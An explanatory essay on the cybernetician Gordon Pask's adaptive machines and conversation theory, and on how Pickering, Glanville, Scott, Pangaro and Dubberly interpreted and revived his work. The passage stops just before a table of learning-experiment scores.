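# Gordon Pask's legacy: how Andrew Pickering, Ranulph Glanville, Bernard Scott, Paul Pangaro and Hugh Dubberly carried his ideas forward

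## Who Gordon Pask was and who took up his work

Gordon Pask (1928–1996) was a British cybernetician who built machines that adapted to the people using them and later developed a theory of how people come to share knowledge. Cybernetics is the study of how animals, machines and organisations steer themselves by feedback. A system acts, registers the effect, and corrects its next action. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in the 1940s after the Greek word for steersman. Pask was a celebrity in the field, though he was hard to follow, and his work was almost forgotten in the decade after his death. Those who have tried to revive it disagree about which part deserves the effort. They include two of his students, Ranulph Glanville and Paul Pangaro, his collaborator Bernard Scott, the historian and sociologist of science Andrew Pickering, and the designer Hugh Dubberly.

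### Career

Pask, the son of a fruit importer, grew up on the Isle of Man, studied geology and mining, and went to Cambridge in 1949 to read medicine. Bird and Di Paolo, in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, pass on a story that he smashed the glass dissecting table with a fire axe during an anatomy exam. Medicine did not suit him, and he graduated in physiology instead. By then he had read Wiener's *Cybernetics* and started building machines with a physicist friend, Robin McKinnon-Wood. In 1953 they founded System Research Ltd with Sheila McKinnon-Wood and Elizabeth Poole, whom Pask later married.

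Glanville and Scott (2001), in *About Gordon Pask*, call the company the "mainstay" of Pask's working life. Its income came from contracts, many of them military, and its clients included the US Army, Navy and Air Force, the British Ministry of Defence, the Home Office and the Road Research Laboratory. MacTutor's *Andrew Gordon Speedie Pask* dates his doctorate in psychology to 1964 and his appointment as professor of cybernetics at Brunel University, in west London, to 1969. He had also worked professionally in cabaret and music hall, and he wrote song lyrics for most of his life. Glanville, in *Conversation and Design*, finds two themes in everything Pask did, interaction and drama, and both were prominent in the machine that made his name.

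### Musicolour

Musicolour was a light show that responded to live music. Pask built the first version in 1953 because he was curious whether a machine could learn to connect sounds with visual patterns.

A musician, usually a pianist, played into a microphone. The sound passed through an amplifier to up to eight filters, each of which picked out one band of pitch or, in later versions, the rhythm or attack of the notes. The machine averaged each filter's output over a short period, and a light came up only if the average was above a threshold.

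Musicolour was more than a switch because its threshold drifted towards the average level of the recent input. A pianist who stayed in one register soon found that the same notes no longer lit anything. The threshold was thus a crude memory of what the machine had just received. *Looping-through*, a diagram on Pangaro's website, shows this stage as a comparator that checks the music against a goal and a history. Pask's circle said that Musicolour "got bored", and Pangaro, in *Questions for conversation theory or conversation theory in one hour*, says this happened after ten or fifteen seconds.

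Each filter also had eight settings. The setting determined which sounds the filter responded to and turned a wheel of colours or patterns that controlled what the audience saw. The machine selected new settings partly by how far a filter's output differed from the others' and partly by how long it had been since a given setting was last used, which pushed it towards variety. When the lights faded, the pianist would try something else, perhaps higher up the keyboard, and the lights would come back. Then the new phrase became part of the recent past, and the threshold began to climb again. If nobody played, the machine grew steadily more sensitive to any noise in the room, and a gain control limited this increase.

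Musicolour's players established which sound went with which colour as they played, by repeating combinations they liked, since the wiring did not fix the pairings. Pask reported that experienced players came to treat the machine as an extension of themselves, though he admitted that his studies of the effect were "rough and ready". Glanville goes further, saying that Musicolour computed a model of the performance and that the musicians came to regard it as another member of the band. Going by Bird and Di Paolo's description, that model amounted to a handful of thresholds and filter settings. The claim about the band therefore rests on accounts of how it felt to play with the machine, and these come mostly from Pask and his friends.

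Musicolour struggled commercially. Pask combined it with marionettes at the Boltons Theatre in London in 1955, but after a week of technical trouble the stage manager left and the show closed. A regular booking at Churchill's Club, a small London nightspot, kept the project from bankruptcy, and people there did dance with the lights. It then moved to the Locarno in Streatham, a ballroom for several thousand, where dancers had too much else to look at. Pask conceded that in rooms that size Musicolour was "another fancy lighting effect", and he shelved it in 1957. The circuitry was the same at both dance venues, but the dancers at the Locarno weren't responding to the lights, so there was no feedback loop between them and the machine.

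### SAKI, and what the two machines share

SAKI, the self-adaptive keyboard instructor, taught a more routine skill and sold better. Pask, Elizabeth Pask and McKinnon-Wood applied for the patent in 1956. The machine trained operators of the Hollerith key punch, a twelve-key device that made holes in cards so that computers could read them. A display showed the trainee which characters to punch, and cue lights were laid out like the keys. For each character, SAKI stored an electrical charge that was higher the faster the trainee had found the right key. Together, the charges formed a running record of what the trainee could and could not yet do.

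The machine then used this record to adjust the lesson. For characters the trainee knew, it allowed less time to answer and dimmed the cue until it disappeared. After a mistake, it restored the cue and the extra time. In a prototype, Pask had raised or lowered the difficulty of the whole exercise at once, and trainees swung between finding it too hard and too easy. Adjusting each character separately solved this problem.

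Bird and Di Paolo report that a novice who trained on SAKI for two 35-minute sessions every working day reached expert speed (7,000 to 10,000 key depressions an hour) in four to six weeks. Pask estimated that SAKI cut training time by 30 to 50 per cent compared with other methods. Scott (1996), in his *Obituary* of Pask, calls it the first adaptive teaching system to go into commercial production. Cybernetic Developments bought the rights in 1961 and leased or sold fifty machines, though some buyers wanted SAKI as a status symbol and needed persuading to train anyone on it.

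Pask built both machines to change along with their users, because no fixed program suits a person for long. A pianist tires or has a new thought, and a trainee improves in jumps and then relapses. Pask looked for the point at which user and machine settled into a steady relation. Neither machine needed an account of what went on in the user's head. Each treated the user as what cyberneticians call a Black Box, a system known only through its inputs and outputs, whose inner mechanism the observer has to supply.

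SAKI had a target speed and error rate because customers were paying for one, whereas Musicolour's whole purpose was a steady relation between performer and machine. From watching people use both machines, Pask came to believe that they worked less for a score than for "some desired stable relationship with the machine". This is plausible for the musicians, but trainee key-punch operators presumably also wanted the job.

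Pangaro wrote in *Dandy of Cybernetics*, his 1996 obituary of Pask for The Guardian, that for Pask, intelligence lay in interaction, not inside a head or a box. This view put Pask at odds with the artificial intelligence of his time, which Pangaro thought treated knowledge as a commodity to collect and store.

### From machines to a theory

Pask's later projects included *Colloquy of Mobiles*, a 1968 installation of hanging figures that signalled to one another with light, and chemical computers that grew their own sensors. But from the late 1960s he worked mainly on theory, while cybernetics was changing too.

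Second-order cybernetics counts the observer as part of the system observed. A psychologist questioning a child about arithmetic is part of the system because the questions help to produce the answers, whereas an engineer studying a thermostat can leave himself out of the account. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist and close ally of Pask, drew the distinction between first-order cybernetics, which he called the study of observed systems, and second-order cybernetics, the study of observing systems (Scott, 2022, *A life in cybernetics*).

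Pask's main contribution to cybernetics was conversation theory, his account of how two participants reach and check a shared understanding of a topic. Each participant builds their own meaning, because neither can pass one directly to the other. They compare their meanings by talking until these match well enough or the two agree to differ.

### The people who took it up

Scott worked with Pask while conversation theory was taking shape. He was a psychology student at Brunel, by his own account an indifferent one, when he first came to System Research on a six-month work placement. He returned after graduating, and the title of Scott (2008), *Working with Gordon Pask (1967-1978)*, gives the dates of his time there. He helped develop CASTE, the Course Assembly System and Tutorial Environment, a teaching system the group used for its learning experiments. Glanville (2013) credits him with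 bringing teachback, a test in which the learner explains the topic back to the teacher, into conversation theory. Pangaro also thinks that some of the work attributed to Pask was done by others, and says that a proper history of who originated the theory has yet to be written.

Werner (2019) names Glanville and Pangaro as the students who developed conversation theory further. Glanville wrote his doctorate under Pask at Brunel, on observation and knowledge as seen in architecture, and was later president of the American Society for Cybernetics. Pangaro met Pask in 1976 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in the laboratory of Nicholas Negroponte, who had hired Pask as a consultant. He soon rented a room in the Pasks' house in Richmond.

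Pickering never belonged to this circle. He holds doctorates in particle physics and science studies, according to the Lisbon Architecture Triennale's biography of him, and is an emeritus professor at Exeter. He came to Pask through his history of British cybernetics, *The Cybernetic Brain* (Pickering, 2010), whose publisher calls its subjects "largely forgotten". Not all the insiders welcomed him. Pickering recalls that when he spoke at cybernetics meetings about ontology, a view of what the world is made of and how it behaves, the "old-guard just made fun of me".

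Dubberly is connected to Pask through Pangaro. In the 2000s the two taught a course on cybernetics for designers at Stanford University, using material Pangaro had saved from Pask's laboratory.

### How the work faded

Glanville thought a scholar's reputation rises at death, then falls, often to the point of invisibility, before it settles. In the 2000s he judged that Pask's work "currently seems nearly invisible".

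Pask's prose was a large part of the reason. Scott, who had helped develop the theory, described some of Pask's writing as "esoteric, pedantic, obscurantist". Glanville thought the trouble was that Pask tended to present the whole theory every time, at full complexity. His lectures were no easier to follow. Pangaro often heard people say as they left that they had understood a tenth of the talk, and that if the rest was as good, Pask was really something.

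There was also no strong institution to carry on Pask's work. He had a chair at Brunel and attracted doctoral students from many countries, but the machines and research teams belonged to a private company that depended on the next contract. When the contracts ran out, the Pasks had to give up the house whose basement held the laboratory. Pangaro's *Brief History of the North American Gordon Pask Archive* describes a skip filling the front drive and a night spent with Pask untangling cables. Pask's team had long before stripped Musicolour for parts to build the next experiment.

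Pask's publications were hard to find. According to the Cybernetics Society, Glanville and Scott compiled a list of 259. The society also lists his last theoretical book, *Interactions of Actors*, as unpublished. The *Pask Collection*, an online guide to his papers, refers readers to congress proceedings from Acapulco, Linz and Tokyo, and to a proposal for a cybernetic theatre that Pask circulated privately.

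Cybernetics was also in decline. Scott dates a backlash to the 1960s, when critics found its claims grandiose and some scientists borrowed its ideas while avoiding the name. Glanville's *A Cybernetic Serendipity* gives an example of Pask's ideas surviving without his name. Axon Technologies, a company that was developing computer memory along the lines of his chemical computers, said it had never heard of him.

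Pangaro's archive was a first remedy. It began in 1976 with a few reprints that Pask pulled out of a suitcase of clothes and lamp wiring, and it grew as Pangaro saved material from being thrown away. Over thirty years it moved with him around the United States, losing its heavy SAKI machines on the way, until some 130 papers and assorted hardware were blocking an exit in a New York hallway. Pangaro put a list of the contents online in 1995, but he received at most a dozen requests a year, which suggests a small readership. By 2007 he noticed that requests came less from technical people and more from historians and people interested in architecture, including Pickering.

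Pangaro has since shipped the papers to the University of Vienna, where they joined the personal archive donated by Pask's daughter Amanda (*North American Gordon Pask Archive*). Vienna had already become the centre of a small revival of interest in Pask. *Pask Present* (Glanville and Müller, 2008) documented an exhibition there of art and design inspired by him, and the local press edition echoraum published an introduction to him in 2007 and a volume of his early papers in 2011.

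Pask's successors differ on what is most worth taking from his work. Pickering values the machines, which he sees as demonstrations of a world where people and things keep surprising one another and adapting. Glanville and Scott put the theory first because it explains how separate minds can come to know something in common without any meaning passing between them. Pangaro and Dubberly want designers to use Pask's ideas, and read his account of conversation as a guide to making systems that people can work with towards goals that neither the people nor the system fixed in advance.

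## Pickering's view: the machines matter most

Pickering came to cybernetics from the history of physics, and he explains it by contrast with physics. Physicists assume that the world has a definite structure, which they try to describe. The British cyberneticians, as he reads them, thought the world could always surprise them, so they built things that could function in it without fully understanding it. Pickering made this case at length in *The Cybernetic Brain*, which has a long chapter on Pask near the end. *Sketches of Another Future* (Pickering, 2010), a talk from a couple of weeks after the book was published, makes the argument more briefly.

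### A world that can always surprise us

The idea starts with Stafford Beer, who founded management cybernetics and worked closely with Pask in the 1950s. In 1959 Beer defined cybernetics as the science of "exceedingly complex systems". Pickering takes this to cover systems too complicated to understand fully, and systems that keep changing, so that knowledge of them goes out of date. Adapting to such a system is a more realistic goal than explaining it.

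Pickering's model case is the homeostat, which the psychiatrist Ross Ashby demonstrated in 1948. Each homeostat turned an input current into an output current, and Ashby connected several so that each one's output disturbed the rest. When the current in a unit passed a set limit, a relay tripped and a switch changed the unit's internal circuit at random. The switching continued until all the currents settled near zero. The units reached this balance by acting on one another, without any unit having a description of its neighbours.

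Pickering calls this back-and-forth a dance of agency. He introduced the phrase in *The Mangle of Practice* (1995), a study of how physicists work, though he had to interpret their work differently from the way they saw it. He found that the homeostat displayed the idea openly. He calls such machines ontological theatre because they act out a view of the world, as an orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, acts out Newton's view of a predictable world. His best-known example from Pask is Musicolour, in which pianist and machine kept adjusting to each other. Two other projects are harder tests of the idea.

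### The threads that grew an ear

Pickering's chapter has one section on Pask's electrochemical threads and another on the "new senses" that came out of them. Bird and Di Paolo give the details. Pask put small platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a current between them. Thin threads of iron formed out of the solution where the current was strongest. A thread conducted better than the liquid around it, so it drew more current, while one that carried none tended to dissolve. Because the current was limited, the threads competed for it, and neighbouring ones sometimes merged.

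Earlier networks also affected later growth in the dish. If Pask redistributed the current, a new network slowly replaced the old one. If he then restored the original distribution of current, the old network tended to grow back, and the longer it had been stable, the faster it returned.

One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and Beer cut sections out of some threads to see what would happen. With the current on, the gap moved along the thread from one electrode to the other and disappeared. They wanted a stranger disturbance, and Pask suggested sound. They measured how the dish responded electrically to noise and rewarded a response with more current, which gave the threads more capacity to grow without specifying what they should grow into. Towards dawn they hung a microphone out of an upstairs window over Baker Street to pick up the traffic. Pask, watching the dish, announced, "It's growing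 an ear," while Beer leaned out of the window.

Pask later described a network that responded to a 50-hertz tone and, after more training, could distinguish it from a 100-hertz tone. He grew others that were sensitive to magnetism or acidity. He thought these networks were fundamentally different from a computer, because a computer's designer knows what each part is for, whereas the networks' parts were only building material whose functions emerged as they assembled.

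If this happened as described, it is an ideal example for Pickering, because Pask did not need to know what structure would do the hearing. But the evidence is thin. Beer gave his account in 2001, more than forty years after the event, and could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the dish. Bird and Di Paolo knew of no independent replication. They do point to the later "evolved radio", which emerged from an experiment by Bird and a colleague with a reconfigurable circuit board. It was probably the first device since Pask's to configure a new kind of sensor for itself. The radio makes the ear more believable, but it can't confirm what the dish on Baker Street did.

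The threads show that a builder can get a useful result from a process without specifying it in advance. That is enough to support Pickering's practical advice, but not his larger claim about what the world is like. Although nobody designed the ear, a patient chemist might have explained every branch in the dish afterwards, so the ear doesn't show that the world is unknowable.

### Colloquy of Mobiles

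Pask built *Colloquy of Mobiles* for *Cybernetic Serendipity*, the exhibition of computer art that Jasia Reichardt organised at London's Institute of Contemporary Arts in 1968. It consisted of five large moving figures, two "males" and three "females". *Replicating 1968*, by Colloquy 2018, the project that later rebuilt the work, describes how the figures behaved.

Each figure had two drives, O and P, which built up until an encounter reduced them. The males hung from a shared bar that turned full circle, and each also swung through 180 degrees on its own axis. A male searched with a lamp that flashed at a rate indicating which drive was active. The females swung through 90 degrees. When the flashes fell on a female's light sensor, the female stopped turning. If her active drive matched the male's, she answered with a sound, and his lamp changed from flashing to a steady beam.

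The female then tilted a mirror up and down to send the beam back. For drive O, the light had to hit a receptor above the male's lamp, and for drive P, one below it. If the light stayed on the right receptor long enough, the male made a sound. The female then lowered its drive by one point and stored the mirror's angle for next time, and the two went back to searching. If the drives differed, or the mirror sent the light to the wrong place, the encounter reinforced nothing.

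Visitors could join in with torches and mirrors. Rosen, in *The Colloquy of Mobiles*, compares the exchanges to chit-chat at a cocktail party or the courtship of a strange animal species. She also calls the work the first example of machines conversing with machines. That claim holds only if "conversing" is reserved for machines that exchange signals about their goals, since Ashby's homeostats had been adjusting to one another twenty years earlier.

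For Pickering, *Colloquy* puts people and things on the same footing, with nobody in charge. But it supports his view less well than the threads do, because Pask worked out the drives, signals and receptors in flowcharts, and design students could later write out a whole encounter in a dozen steps. The unpredictable part was which figures would meet and how a visitor with a torch would respond. A stored mirror angle is also a little knowledge about a partner, which fits poorly with the claim that the work puts doing before knowing.

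### The Fun Palace

Pickering extends the argument to architecture with the Fun Palace, a project of the theatre director Joan Littlewood in the early 1960s. The building was planned in detail but never built. It was meant to house education, sport, theatre and whatever else people wanted, and to change shape as their uses changed. Pask contributed a control system that would "get bored", like Musicolour. Once people had settled into a routine, the building would do something else to prompt them to find a new use for it.

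Pickering sees the Fun Palace and its users as a large set of homeostats, adjusting to find an arrangement that suits them all for a while. Some of the project's supporters also hoped that new kinds of spaces would produce new kinds of people, an idea they took from the Situationist International, a French radical movement. Pickering notes that nobody ever tested this. Musicolour's failure at the Locarno is a reason to doubt it, since the Fun Palace would also have had to hold a large crowd's attention, with people doing many different things.

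Smaller projects got further. Glanville and Müller describe the Interactive Architecture Workshop at the Bartlett, University College London's architecture school, which by 2008 had been developing Pask's idea of interaction for fifteen years. Its director, Stephen Gage, and Chris Leung were studying devices that use wax to drive a piston. The wax melts as the air warms and hardens as it cools, so the device can adjust a building's climate without a computer.

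### The quarrel with second-order cybernetics

None of the eighteen headings in Pickering's Pask chapter mentions conversation theory. A. M. Andrew, who reviewed the book for the journal *Kybernetes* in 2011, also noticed that Pickering favours the theatrical side of Pask over the formal theory. Pickering does use Pask's word "conversation", but for any open-ended exchange that changes both parties, including one between a pianist and a light show.

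He thinks the field made the opposite choice, and on page 26 of the book he mocks second-order cybernetics for it. In his parody, its followers dismiss tortoises (small wheeled robots), homeostats and Musicolour machines as "just history", the sort of thing they did in their youth, and say "now we do serious epistemology", the study of how we know things. The quoted words are Pickering's own, so they are evidence of his irritation, not of what second-order cyberneticians said.

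He returned to the theme in the summer of 2025, at a Cybernetics Society meeting at Loughborough University. Pickering (2025), in *Pickering's Cybernetics*, told the members that their subject had been "a bright and sparkly thing" from the 1940s to the 1960s but was now a backwater. The societies he knew focused mainly on organisations and governance, built around Beer's model of how a firm stays viable, and on second-order cybernetics, which studies conversation and the observer. He asked whether it was too provocative to say that neither topic had much sparkle.

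Pickering explained that since the 1970s cybernetics had shifted towards human topics such as management, conversation and ethics, and things had dropped out. Yet things had attracted the public, who had wondered at the robot tortoises on television and gone out on Saturday nights to hear Pask. He complained that the journal *Cybernetics and Human Knowing* makes a point of including art but prints static paintings and never anything like Musicolour.

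He also thought the field was ignoring possible allies, including philosophers and social scientists interested in how people and things shape each other, and Buddhists, who had recently been his most sympathetic audience ever. He wanted conferences, art shows and even new universities to bring everyone together, and he mentioned Pangaro's #NewMacy meetings as an echo of the conferences that launched cybernetics. His own small attempt had gone well at first but had not lasted. He was no longer sure that cybernetics could be the centre of such an alliance, or that it should keep the name.

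### Whose view of the world is it?

In the same talk Pickering conceded that his story "isn't anything you can find explicitly in the writings of any cybernetician", Pask included. They never even used the word "ontology". He had looked for an essence common to all their work, decided that this was a mistake, and "made up my own story" from parts of it. He still thinks the story goes deeper than the writings he took it from and opens up new projects.

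The concession does not defeat Pickering's argument, because people often act on assumptions they never write down, and a machine can be good evidence of what its builder assumed. But Pickering also chose which machines to discuss, and he says openly that he picked the strands that appeal to him. A reader who started from SAKI and conversation theory would conclude that Pask cared a great deal about what people know and how to check it. Pickering's version is therefore weak as an account of what Pask thought he was doing. It is much stronger as an invitation to build more such machines, because that doesn't depend on Pask having agreed.

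In her review *Cybernetics in Action*, Fazi (2011) finds Pickering's ontology vague. She notes that his book relies largely on examples to show how ontology differs from epistemology, and that he says little about how action changes what exists. She is also not fully persuaded by his sharp opposition between representing the world and performing in it. Pask's machines support her doubt. SAKI used a running record of its trainee's skill to act on the trainee, so it was representing and performing at once.

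Fazi also finds computer science missing from the book, and wonders what people would be typing into today if Beer's biological computers had received the money that went into digital ones. In *Is the Network a Brain?*, Goodwin reports a harsher form of this criticism from the historian Philip Mirowski, who accuses Pickering of ignoring the computer, the emblematic product of the cybernetic worldview. Goodwin himself was intrigued by the book, though he thinks the British tradition had little influence even within cybernetics. He calls Pask the book's strongest example of another future for computing and society, but finds it hard to imagine "his cybernetic present".

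### The charge of control

A much older criticism holds that cybernetics is a science of control, rooted in Wiener's wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. Pickering dismisses the objection to its origins as a "doctrine of original sin". He argues that a science is not permanently tainted by its origins, and in any case the British strand grew out of psychiatry.

Pickering himself shows that psychiatry is hardly a reassuring origin. Ashby imagined a "Blitz therapy" that combined LSD, hypnosis and electric shocks to force patients back to something like normality. Pickering explains this with Ashby's homeostat. Ashby could leave every unit free to change, or fix one and make the others adapt to it, as Blitz therapy fixed the doctor and made the patient adapt. Pickering wants to keep the version in which both sides change, and he says the projects he admires leave room for whatever the world has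 to offer instead of imposing a plan on it.

That is a fair test of Pask's machines. Musicolour passes, but SAKI fails because it adapted to its trainees only to bring them to a fixed target. Beer, who tried SAKI and admired it, wrote, "In short, you are being conditioned." Pask himself defined teaching in 1961 as "control over the acquisition of a skill". Goodwin also repeats Mirowski's point that the US Office of Naval Research funded Pask for fifteen years. That funding makes it harder to treat Pask as an outsider to military control, though it does not establish what his machines did.

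By 2025 Pickering had moved some way towards the critics. He said cybernetics "can be police-science", though people can also use it to criticise those in power. He was annoyed that cyberneticians ignored the criticism instead of answering it. He pointed out that the Cybernetics Society had just launched a series called *Badlands*, whose first instalment was about policing the internet.

### What Pask's students did with the machines

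There are two large exceptions to Pickering's complaint that the mainstream has abandoned the machines, and Pask's own students were responsible for both. One was *Pask Present*, an exhibition that Glanville originated and curated with Gage and the artist Richard Brown. It ran in Vienna from 26 March to 4 April 2008 alongside a European cybernetics congress. The American Society for Cybernetics, one of the bodies Pickering criticizes as narrow, was a sponsor.

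Several exhibits took up Pask's ideas, but nothing he made was on show because, according to Glanville and Müller, none of it survives. Brown displayed glasses of solution in which copper threads competed for current, an experiment in the spirit of Pask's dish. Robert Davis and Usman Haque filled a space with devices that exchanged rising and falling tones. A device slowly changed its behaviour if it detected too much of one kind of tone. Ruairi Glynn's three robotic sculptures danced for visitors and used face recognition to detect whether anyone was paying attention. They dropped the dances that failed and passed the successful ones on to each other.

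Glanville complained that artists were rediscovering the cybernetics of 1968 and ignoring what had happened since, and that even second-order cyberneticians spent too much time "eulogising the dead old men". His own piece, *Slow*, showed abstract images that changed almost too gradually to notice. Viewers had to decide whether anything had moved, which for Glanville made the observer part of the work. So Pickering's parody does not fit Glanville, who combined machines with serious epistemology.

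The other exception is a full-size replica of *Colloquy*, which Pangaro and the fabricator TJ McLeish built with design students at the College for Creative Studies in Detroit for the work's fiftieth anniversary in 2018. In *Colloquy of Mobiles 2018 Project*, Pangaro and McLeish describe how the team reconstructed the original design. Pask had written his account before the original existed, and it gave the wrong position for the sensors on the males. The team checked it against films from 1968 and used old photographs to work out the shape of the females, which the designer Yolanda Sonnabend had created.

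They set out to keep the size and look of the figures, their movements, and the timing of their responses. They did not try to save the original electronics, which they call "a large and complex analogue morass". Pask and the man responsible for the electromechanical side were dead, and the team could not at first trace Mark Dowson, who had built the circuits. By September 2019, *Colloquy 2018 is going to Centre Pompidou and ZKM* (2019) had reported new historical material connected with Dowson. The replica runs on small programmable controllers, with servo motors and LED lights.

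This works for *Colloquy*, whose behaviour followed rules that someone could write down again, but it would not work for the threads. Pask wanted to show that their design came from the material itself, and a digital copy would leave that out.

The replica went on show at the Centre Pompidou in Paris on 26 February 2020, and Pickering and Pangaro sat on a panel there called "Dead Ends and the Future of Cybernetics". The pandemic closed the exhibition in March. Staff then moved the figures to the ZKM Center for Art and Media in Karlsruhe, Germany. *Colloquy of Mobiles at ZKM* (2021) reports that they joined the permanent collection there. The figures stood still until McLeish could travel to Karlsruhe to get them working again. *It's Alive! Colloquy of Mobiles at ZKM* shows them in full motion at the opening of the museum's *BioMedia* exhibition.

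## Glanville's and Scott's view: the theory of knowing matters most

A replica of *Colloquy* shows how Pask's figures behaved, but it doesn't explain why he turned from building such things to developing a theory of learning. Scott (2021), in *Cybernetics for the Social Sciences*, calls Pickering's book excellent in many ways but complains that it treats conversation theory perfunctorily. He considers the theory arguably the most comprehensive account of human thought and communication that cybernetics has produced. Glanville also puts the theory at the centre of Pask's work, though his argument is different.

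### What it means to understand a topic

Pask defined a concept as "a procedure that recalls, recognises, constructs or maintains a relation", whereas psychologists often treat it as a stored description, such as a list of features that all horses share. For Pask, someone who has the concept of a circle can, for example, draw one or pick one out from other shapes. In *Styles and Strategies of Learning*, Pask (1976) adds that a memory is a procedure for reproducing a concept, so on this view people rebuild what they know each time they use it.

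Pask distinguished between "how" and "why" questions about a topic. A learner answers a "how" question by doing something, such as drawing a circle, and a "why" question by explaining the topic in terms of other topics. As Scott sets out the theory, a learner understands a topic only if they can answer both. Teacher and learner exchange questions and answers at each level, and they share a place to try things out, which Pask called a modelling facility and which can be a laboratory or just pen and paper. In teachback, the learner must both explain the topic and demonstrate it.

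In Pangaro's example, one participant derives the topic of a circle from two other topics, a compass and a plane. Suppose a teacher, A, says that a compass with its point fixed on a flat surface will draw a circle. The learner, B, could repeat this without understanding it, so A asks B to draw a circle and say why it is one. B draws it and explains that the legs of the compass stayed the same distance apart, so every point on the line is equally far from the centre. If B had let the compass point slip, or had said that any closed curve is a circle, A would have noticed and tried another explanation.

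An entailment mesh is Pask's map of such relations. If T stands for the circle, P for the compass and Q for the plane, the mesh runs in every direction:

- P and Q together give T.
- T and Q together give P.
- T and P together give Q.

So a learner who knows about circles and flat surfaces should be able to work back to the idea of an instrument that draws circles on flat surfaces. An ordinary syllabus runs only from basic topics to advanced ones. Pask wanted the loops because topics that lead back to one another form a stable whole, and someone who forgets one can rebuild it from the rest.

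Now suppose B already thought of a circle as the path of a taut string (R) around a peg (S). A and B each have to work through the other's derivation. If both succeed, they share a topic that either can reach from compass and plane or from string and peg. Pask called this an agreement over an understanding. He wrote the shared topic as T* because A's idea of a circle still includes experiences that B never had. This standard is stricter than ordinary agreement, since two people can accept a statement that neither could explain.

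Pask also used the term "P-individual" (P for "psychological") for a system of concepts that keeps reproducing itself, and "M-individual" (M for "mechanical") for the body or machine that runs it. The two need not correspond one to one. A woman arguing with herself has several P-individuals in one body, while a conversation between two friends is a single P-individual in two bodies. Scott stresses that the distinction is only a useful way of talking, and that Pask was not claiming that mind and matter are separate.

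Pask wanted all this to count as a strict scientific theory, with a conservation law like those in physics. As Pangaro remembers it, Pask said in every lecture that conversation conserves consciousness. He meant that people carry a shared awareness away with them when they stop talking. Physicists can measure mass and energy, but Pangaro offers no comparable measure of consciousness, and without one the law is a metaphor.

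### Glanville's argument from the Black Box

Glanville starts with B. F. Skinner, the American behaviourist psychologist, who treated an organism as a Black Box and inferred its mechanism from stimulus and response. Glanville objects that Skinner left out his own part as observer. The observer chooses the stimuli and invents a mechanism to connect them to the responses, and each response affects what the observer tries next. Ashby had made the same point in 1958 when he wrote of box and investigator that "each acts on the other". The behaviour therefore belongs to the circular system that observer and box form. The observer's explanation may work very well, but nobody can open the box to check whether it is true.

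People are in the same position with one another, because nobody can inspect a meaning in someone else's head. When A speaks, B receives only sounds and has to build a meaning from them. B then puts this meaning into different words, and A builds another meaning from those and compares it with the original. If the two are close enough, A concludes that B has understood. If not, A tries again.

This applies the feedback loop of early cybernetics to conversation. In *And he was magic*, Glanville (2001) describes a gunner who sees a shell miss, adjusts the aim and fires again, without needing to understand the physics of the gun. A corrects B's understanding in much the same way, without needing to know how B's mind works.

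A can only compare two of A's own meanings. Glanville thinks A cannot compare A's meaning with B's, and calls any attempt to do so "fraudulent". This is a convincing description of how people check that they have understood each other, but the check is weak, because A will not find out if B has a quite different idea that happens to produce acceptable replies.

Pask's "how" level reduces this problem, because A can watch B draw the circle. The drawing doesn't reveal B's meaning either, but it is harder to fake than a paraphrase, and a third person can inspect it. Glanville describes the exchange only as utterances, which leaves out the part of the theory that best answers the worry about private meanings.

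### Does conversation come before code?

Glanville contrasts conversation with the model of communication that the American mathematician Claude Shannon published with Warren Weaver in 1949. In that model, a transmitter turns a message into a signal, noise may damage the signal, and a receiver turns it back into a message. Sender and receiver share a fixed set of possible messages, and the aim is for the receiver to recover the one that was sent. Shannon measured information by the number of yes-or-no choices needed to pick out a message. For example, the number 8, which is 1000 in binary, takes four.

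Glanville argues that coding assumes the meaning sent is the meaning received. This is unfair to Shannon, whose theory leaves meaning out, as Glanville says earlier in the same paper. Scott is more careful, and suggests that "data transmission" would be a better name for what Shannon measured. Glanville's criticism does apply to people who use the model for teaching and assume that students will understand a clear lecture as the lecturer meant it.

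Glanville claims, more boldly, that conversation has to come before any code. People cannot use a code until they agree that it is one and how it works, and they have to negotiate that agreement. Somebody had to invent Morse code, for example, and others had to accept it. Anyone who starts with the code has therefore assumed what they were meant to explain.

The claim is too strong as a general one. In his summary of Pask's model, Pangaro puts language before exchange, because the participants need at least some shared means of conveying meaning to begin with. *Colloquy*, which Glanville offers as an example of conversation, is also a problem for the claim. Pask decided in advance what each flash and sound would signal, so the figures had a code before they exchanged anything.

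Glanville could answer that Pask had to talk to his colleagues to design the code, but they talked in English, which none of them had negotiated. Glanville says that he is discussing individuals, and that the shared meanings of a social language need a different discussion. But most codes come from such a language. His argument does establish the narrower point that a code cannot settle every question about its own use, so when it fails, people have to talk about it to repair it.

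### CASTE and THOUGHTSTICKER

Pask's group also built teaching systems based on the theory and ran experiments with them. CASTE, which Pask described with Scott in 1973, taught subjects such as probability theory. A large display showed the course topics and the links between them. Below it, the student had a console for choosing topics, a modelling facility for working on problems, and the Belief and Opinion Sampling System (BOSS), which recorded how sure the student was about each topic.

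A student stated an aim, explored the map and chose a route through it. At the start, the student and the system agreed on a strategy. Scott calls this agreement a learning contract, and it usually made progress depend on successful teachback. The system required explanations and demonstrations along the way, and a topic's light turned green once the student had shown satisfactory understanding.

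CASTE was still a lesson, in which an expert mapped the subject and set the standard of success. Glanville's ideal of conversation is more equal. In Scott's paraphrase, it requires participants, among other things, to respect each other's different understandings, be ready to treat surprises as chances to learn, and refuse to use social position to force a view on anyone. Students could reasonably question how far CASTE met these requirements, since they could not move on until they had met its standard.

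The next system, THOUGHTSTICKER, gave users more control by letting them build their own maps. A user entered a fragment of knowledge, such as that a circle comes from a compass and a plane. The software added links to turn the fragment into a circular mesh, then pruned some of them to produce a different route through the same topics. For example, it might suggest starting from the circle and explaining the compass. It manipulated only the links, without using the meaning of "circle", and the user could accept, change or reject the suggestion.

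### Holists and serialists

The group's best-known finding is about how people learn when they have to prove that they understand. In work they published in 1972, Pask and Scott asked students to learn the classification of two kinds of animals, the Clobbits and the Gandlemullers. Because the animals were imaginary, no student could know anything about them beforehand.

Students tended to approach this in one of two ways. Serialists took one topic at a time and moved on only when they were certain of it. A serialist might ask which kind of Gandlemuller had no "sprongs". Holists worked on several topics at once and looked for broad patterns, such as whether more kinds of one animal than of another had "mounds". Some holists invented their own categories. One decided that the kinds discovered first were gentle and the later ones aggressive, although the material mentioned neither temperament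 nor order of discovery. Pask reports that the invented categories later helped the student describe real differences.

The experimenters then taught some students in a way that matched their strategy and others in a way that did not. Pask's 1976 summary of the early results gives these average scores:

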